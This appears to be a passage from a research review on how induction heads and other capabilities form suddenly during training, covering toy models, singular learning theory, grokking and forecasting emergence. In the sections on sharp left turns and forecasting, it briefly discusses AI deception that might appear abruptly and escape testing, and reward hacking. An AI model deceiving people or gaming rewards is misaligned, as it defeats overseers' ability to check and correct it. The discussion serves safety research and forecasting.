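This changes the original picture because one part can begin learning without the others. A plain product of three numbers that starts at exactly zero stays at zero, but softmax attention never starts from nothing because its weights must add up to 1. The proof also gives a plausible reading of Singh and colleagues' plateau, in which a model that weighs the two visible labels equally has already learned some copying but its attention still has to improve. On this reading, learning is partly sequential, with feedback mainly between the later parts.

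Other work also identifies attention as the part of the model that learns slowly. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses training from small weights as a series of moves between saddle points. In the first stage, the query and key weights stay tiny because their gradient vanishes to first order at the origin, while other weights settle into a rank-1 structure. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) finds that slow learning of the attention pattern prolongs plateaus on algorithmic tasks, but leaves open why this learning is slow.

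Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that is harder for the multiplicative account to explain. They isolate the previous-token step, the subcircuit that Singh and colleagues never trained alone, and calculate which attention pattern becomes most probable as the amount of training data grows. With softmax, the most probable pattern jumps from uniform attention to previous-token attention at about 300 training sequences in their example. With linear attention, which omits softmax, the model first learns to attend uniformly and then shifts gradually to the previous token. They confirmed the softmax jump by training with Adam.

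Both versions multiply an attention pattern by output weights, so multiplication alone can't explain why only one of them jumps. When the post came out, Nanda asked how softmax would affect the toy model, saying it "feels 'S-curve-ey'", and this result suggests he was right to ask. But the result concerns the amount of data rather than training time, so it doesn't show that a linear head would learn without an S-curve during a single run.

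### Induction heads in language models

Experiments on language models are less specific about the mechanism. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) finds that the training examples that contribute most to induction heads are spread evenly over training instead of clustering around the jump. Influential examples from before or after the jump also worked when swapped into that period, and the heads kept developing even when 95 per cent of the examples in that period were masked. These results fit the toy model well, because it also makes steady progress before its drop. They count against the idea that a few special examples trigger the change.

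Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the weight that training gave to tokens that induction helps to predict. Extra weight made induction heads form sooner and become stronger, while suppressing these tokens almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. Similarly, a weaker target lengthens the plateau in the toy model. But almost any theory in which training rewards induction would predict the same result, so it only weakly supports the toy model.

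Larger models with several interchangeable heads can apparently also replace the ones that first made the induction circuit work. The toy model's equations for the initial drop can't describe this replacement, since its vectors grow towards fixed targets and stay there. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks individual heads in models with about a billion parameters and finds that membership of the induction circuit changes substantially. In one of them, OLMoE, the two strongest heads at formation attended to the induction target 165 and 156 times as much as a uniform baseline, but only 3 and 1 times as much by the end of training.

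### The dispute with singular learning theory

Singular learning theory offers another way to think about sudden changes in training. It is a geometric theory of models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. As Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, sets out, it compares regions of parameter space by their free energy, approximately

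F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the best loss in the region, and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the region's effective complexity. According to the theory, the region with the lowest F is the most probable given the data. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a coefficient 5 higher. The simpler region is more probable until n reaches about 4,200, and the lower-loss region is more probable after that. This switch is called a Bayesian phase transition because it is a change in which parameters are most probable given the data.

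Researchers who use this theory had divided the training of a 3-million-parameter transformer into stages. The transformer starts with pairs of adjacent tokens. It then learns to use position, along with common phrases of two to four tokens, and later forms a previous-token head and heads that do something like induction. In an online discussion of the work, a commenter argued that the multi-component view "totally explains" the results and makes stronger predictions. On this view, each ability appears once the components it needs are in place.

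That is a good explanation of why some abilities come after others, but "totally" is an overstatement. The multi-component view predicts the order only if we already know which components depend on which, and it doesn't predict how long each stage should last in a real transformer.

A similar exchange followed the announcement of Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. A commenter doubted that anyone had found true phase transitions outside toy models, and guessed that induction heads formed through the multi-component effect, with no change in the minimum of any energy-like quantity. A researcher involved in a 2023 paper on phase transitions by Chen, Lau and colleagues replied. He or she distinguished Bayesian transitions from dynamical ones, in which training spends some time near one critical point (a place where the gradient is zero) and then comes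 under the influence of another. Both agreed that Jermyn and Shlegeris's examples show dynamical transitions.

Dynamical and Bayesian transitions can coexist. According to the reply, a Bayesian transition usually underlies a dynamical one if the later region has the higher learning coefficient, at least when there is enough data. The researcher conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy models. On this reading, the two accounts mostly explain different things. The multiplicative equations describe how gradient descent leaves a plateau, while free energy describes which solution is more probable given the data.

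Later work has given the theory mixed support. Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. In 168 networks that grokked modular addition, the relationship was weak but in the expected direction. In a second kind of toy network, its direction depended on how he detected the transitions, and he judged the result inconclusive. His results for complexity were better. In linear networks of limited rank, like those in the post, the measured coefficient rose with rank roughly as the theory predicts. This fits the reply's condition if learning each additional pair of vectors also raises the coefficient, but he compared separately trained networks, not the stages of a single run.

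*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) applies the Bayesian approach to Pythia-14M, a small language model, which it retrained and saved every 100 steps. A Bayesian measure of how strongly repeated pieces of text influence one another rose at about the time the induction heads formed. The two are clearly related, but this correlation can't show that the most probable region of parameters switched.

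Lavie and colleagues' result bears more directly on the commenter's guess. Their calculation uses an energy-like function of the attention pattern, and with softmax the function's lowest point jumps from one pattern to the other. So in a one-layer model trained specifically to copy the previous token, at least one part of an induction circuit has the kind of Bayesian transition the commenter doubted was involved. It is still unknown whether the full circuit has one in an ordinary language model.

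## What the model implies for predicting emergent capabilities

Researchers use "emergence" for two kinds of sudden improvement. One happens during a single training run, as when induction heads form. The other appears across finished models of different sizes, when small models do no better than chance at a task and models above a certain size do much better. Jermyn and Shlegeris's equations describe a single run, so applying them to comparisons between models requires further assumptions.

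### From one training run to models of different sizes

The simplest way to apply the toy model to emergence with scale is to treat a bigger model as one that has trained for longer. In the 100-dimensional example, the loss is 0.44 if training stops at time 2 and 0.05 if it stops at time 4. If extra size moved a model further along this curve, a series of finished models of increasing size would trace the same S-shape as a single training run. This would require models of all sizes to learn the task through the same mechanism, and bigger models to be further along when training ended.

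In the toy model, increasing a model's size only delays the drop in loss. Bigger models use vectors with more dimensions, which start closer to perpendicular to their targets, and doubling the number of dimensions delays the drop by about 0.35 units of time. Real models benefit from size in ways the equations leave out, such as having more heads that might start in a useful position. But size doesn't always matter much, since Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form after similar amounts of text in models of very different sizes.

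The best evidence connecting jumps within a training run to jumps between model sizes comes from *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which compared checkpoints from many points in the training of language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Models of different sizes did about equally well on the tasks studied when they had the same pretraining loss (the loss on general text). For those tasks, it is therefore reasonable to treat the two kinds of jump as the same event. The result doesn't show whether interacting components cause the jump.

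### Whether a plateau gives any warning

Someone who only tests what the model can do would learn almost nothing during the plateau, even though the overlap is growing. Nanda explained why this could be dangerous in his August 2022 study with Lieberum. If most circuits form suddenly, capabilities such as deception might also appear suddenly. Regular testing would catch a model that is clumsy at deception at first, but not one that goes straight from never trying to deceive people to doing it better than any human. He called this highly speculative, since deception might depend on many circuits and so develop gradually.

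The same equations also support a more hopeful view, because the ratio of the useful part of each vector to the irrelevant part grows exponentially at a steady rate and is easy to extrapolate. In the million-dimensional example, a researcher could use two measurements taken by time 2 to predict that the ratio will reach 1 at time 6.9, just as the loss begins to fall quickly. But measuring the ratio requires the target vectors, so the researcher would already have to know what the network was going to learn.

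### Grokking as a test case

Nanda and Lieberum's network is a real transformer on which this can be checked. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which describes how a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113. Here sums wrap around after 112 like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training example right but did badly on the remaining pairs. It got nearly all of those right only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

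They found that the finished network represents each number as a rotation around a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It scores each possible answer c using cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It does this at five frequencies w at once, and the five waves reinforce one another only at the right answer.

This made it possible to measure how far an unfinished network relied on the rotation algorithm. One measure, excluded loss, is the loss on the training examples after the researcher deletes the five key frequencies from the network's output. The deletion hardly changes the loss of a network that has memorised its examples, because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, but it greatly raises the loss of a network that uses the algorithm.

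For roughly the first 1,000 epochs, excluded loss fell along with the training loss as the network memorised. It then rose until about epoch 9,000, while the training loss and the test loss (the loss on the unused pairs) stayed nearly flat. The test loss fell only between about epochs 9,000 and 13,000. In the 2023 paper, these boundaries are slightly later, at 1,400, 9,400 and 14,000. Either way, the general algorithm was measurably forming for about 8,000 epochs before the network's answers to new sums improved much.

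Nanda's comment that the toy model covers much of this seems right, with the large exception of memorisation. The loss calculated from only the algorithm's part of the output drops quickly between about epochs 8,000 and 12,000, as one would expect from parts that strengthen one another. The ordinary test loss falls slightly later because the memorised answers interfere with new sums until weight decay removes them. The network never grokked without weight decay or a similar penalty, whereas weight decay lengthens the plateau in the toy model, which has nothing to memorise. When Nanda and Lieberum trained on 95 per cent of the pairs, the training and test losses dropped sharply together, which is much closer to the toy model's S-curve.

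However, excluded loss was available too late to forecast the jump. Nanda said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that he had concentrated on understanding the final network, and that the story of its training "just fell out". Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come. Nanda later had some success predicting the jump from the main directions in which the network changes during training, but he needed copies of the network saved after the jump to find those directions.

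### The argument over sharp left turns

AI safety researchers use the phrase "sharp left turn" for a sudden leap in capabilities that might leave no chance to practise making the system safe. According to one online post, such leaps might be visible in advance. The post used seven tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Accuracy on these tasks turned sharply upward at a certain model size, but the probability that the models assigned to the correct answers had been rising smoothly all along. If deception or power-seeking followed the same pattern, researchers could track the probability of such behaviour before any model displayed it.

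A critic asked which point on the smooth trend marked the coming jump. Nobody had checked whether the trend looked any different for tasks that never jumped, and almost any improving model might produce a smooth trend. The post was then revised to claim only that the trend could show whether a behaviour would appear, not when. Even that claim may be too strong, because a rising probability of the right answer can just mean that the model has become better at producing plausible answers. Another commenter pointed to a test in which the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together and separated only after about 10²² operations of training compute.

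Nanda said in the same discussion that he still expected phase changes to be important. Someone replied that his grokking results were a reason for hope, since they suggest that people can watch a capability form if they know what to look for. This works best for circuits that recur across models, because researchers who have analyzed an induction head in one model can look for signs of it in the next. They have no such example for a capability that no model has yet developed.

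### Smooth loss curves as sums of small drops

Nanda and Lieberum also conjectured that sudden drops in loss are everywhere, and that averaging hides them even more completely than it hides the formation of induction heads. If a model learns a thousand skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its total loss curve looks smooth.

They found a small version of this in a transformer that adds five-digit numbers. The answer has six digits, and the loss on each digit had its own sudden drop. With fifteen-digit numbers, there were sixteen drops. The total loss looks smooth only if the drops happen at different times, though. In another task, the network learned ten similar rules at about the same time, and the combined curve was much less bumpy than the one for addition.

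It is easy to separate the loss by digit, but most skills don't come with labels. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find hidden drops without naming the skills first. It works as follows:

1. At regular intervals during training, find the directions in parameter space along which the loss curves most sharply.
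2. For each token, estimate how much of the change in its loss came from movement along each direction.
3. For each direction, group the tokens whose loss changed in a similar way at similar times.
4. Check what the tokens in each group have in common.

One test of this used a transformer with 9 million parameters that adds two three-digit numbers. The network has to learn each digit position and how to carry a 1 from one column to the next. The average loss was flat after about step 1,000 of 10,000, so any breakthrough after that counted as hidden.

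| Basis for grouping tokens | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in each token's loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change due to single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but only POLCA produced a nearly pure group of carries. Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as commas after a parenthetical phrase. The loss along some of these directions changed suddenly while the tokens' overall loss stayed smooth.

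Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the moment when a curve speeds up most, and even a gently sloping curve has one. So their 36 per cent figure for hidden breakthroughs shows that many groups speed up late, but not that each follows an S-curve. For each direction, they also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, on average about half the tokens. The study is good evidence that a flat average can hide separate events, but weaker evidence that models learn everything in sudden steps, and it doesn't test what causes the steps.

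Such events may be hard to use as warnings in practice, because a behaviour like deception may draw on so many small transitions that no one could isolate the important ones. In another online discussion, one researcher suggested starting with the large transitions and moving on to smaller ones as the tools improve, but that helps only if the dangerous capabilities arise from large transitions.

A behaviour that needs several skills to work at once can improve much faster than the skills themselves. If it needs ten skills, and each independently works 80 per cent of the time, the behaviour succeeds 11 per cent of the time. If each skill improves to 95 per cent, the behaviour succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A commenter on the sharp-left-turn post guessed that deception would develop quite smoothly, because combinations of many changes tend to be smooth. If so, ordinary tests would give some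 warning even if nobody could trace the circuits. But the guess assumes that each part contributes separately.

### Sudden jumps with other causes

The same arithmetic applies to a test that gives credit only when all ten tokens of an answer are right. Accuracy can jump even though the model improves steadily at each token. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this kind of scoring had produced the reported emergent abilities of large models. It certainly accounts for some of them. But Snell and colleagues found a sudden improvement on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, even when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer. Barez and colleagues also cite abrupt changes in continuous measures and in the loss on individual examples.

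Scoring can't explain an S-curve in the training loss itself, which is what Jermyn and Shlegeris asked about when they wondered whether some S-curves don't involve multi-component tasks. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, provides an example. Suppose the chance of success p depends on one adjustable number θ through p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and training maximises the average reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

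dθ/dt = p(1 − p)  and  dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

p takes about 95 units of time to rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent and only 13 more to reach 50 per cent. There is a single component, but it starts slowly because a model that rarely succeeds rarely gets a reward to learn from. With cross-entropy loss, the slope would be largest at the start. So the answer to the post's question is yes, although this example depends on an objective that Jermyn and Shlegeris didn't consider.

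The structure of the data can also produce a threshold, as Lubana and colleagues proposed in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (ICLR 2025). Percolation theory studies when scattered links join into one large network. Suppose there are 1,000 objects and 10,000 properties, and each training example links one object to one property. At first the links form many small clusters. A single large cluster starts to form once there are more than about 3,200 random links, out of 10 million possible. A model that generalises along these links could then suddenly handle many combinations it has never seen. Lubana and colleagues found that transformers trained on an artificial language behaved roughly this way. This could happen alongside the multiplicative mechanism, since a threshold in the data doesn't determine how the network learns.

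### Attempts to predict when a skill will appear

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* comes closest to turning equations like those in the post into a forecast. It represents each skill as a product of learned numbers and assumes that some skills are much more common in the data than others. A skill that comes up a tenth as often has a tenth of the gradient, so it takes about ten times as long to learn. With one fitted parameter, the model reproduced when several skills appeared in a two-layer network trained on many parity tasks at once. It also accounts for network size, since a network with limited capacity learns the most common skills and a larger one can add rarer ones. Applying it to a language model would require a list of separate skills and their frequencies, which nobody has.

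Snell and colleagues avoid the need for such a list by training weak models further on the task of interest, a step called finetuning. Finetuned models begin to succeed at a higher pretraining loss, that is, earlier in training, and more finetuning data moves this point earlier still. Snell and colleagues describe accuracy with a line that is flat until the pretraining loss L falls below a threshold E:

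accuracy = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

The threshold is E = k(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. They fitted this formula using only 3-billion-parameter models, finetuned on varying amounts of data, then extrapolated it down to the few examples that fit in a prompt to predict when a model will succeed without finetuning. They checked the predictions against the larger models.

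| Benchmark | Task | Furthest successful prediction, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times ahead |

Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. The figure for GSM8K is a little generous, because one prediction made with more compute failed. For comparison, they note that OpenAI has predicted performance 1,000 times ahead on tasks where models had already begun to succeed. Snell and colleagues also predicted that the LLaMA 2 models would start to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't check this because the largest model had 70 billion.

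In the toy model, concentrating on a task strengthens its gradient, which shortens the plateau. This may be one reason finetuning works. But Snell and colleagues don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an ability that is already there. Their method also needs training examples for the capability, so it can't predict one that nobody has thought to test.

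By November 2026, Barez and colleagues could list several other kinds of forecast. Researchers can use a small sample of queries to estimate the risk of rare harmful answers across up to a thousand times as many queries. Another method uses measurements taken during training to predict reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward without doing what people wanted. It ranks a case that leads to reward hacking as riskier than one that doesn't 82 per cent of the time. Neither method predicts when a new circuit will form.

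Internal measurements are still mostly useful in hindsight. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which attention patterns for grammar, or circuits for recalling facts, formed before the corresponding ability improved. The local learning coefficient from singular learning theory also changes around known events in training, but researchers matched those changes to the events afterwards. No one has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.
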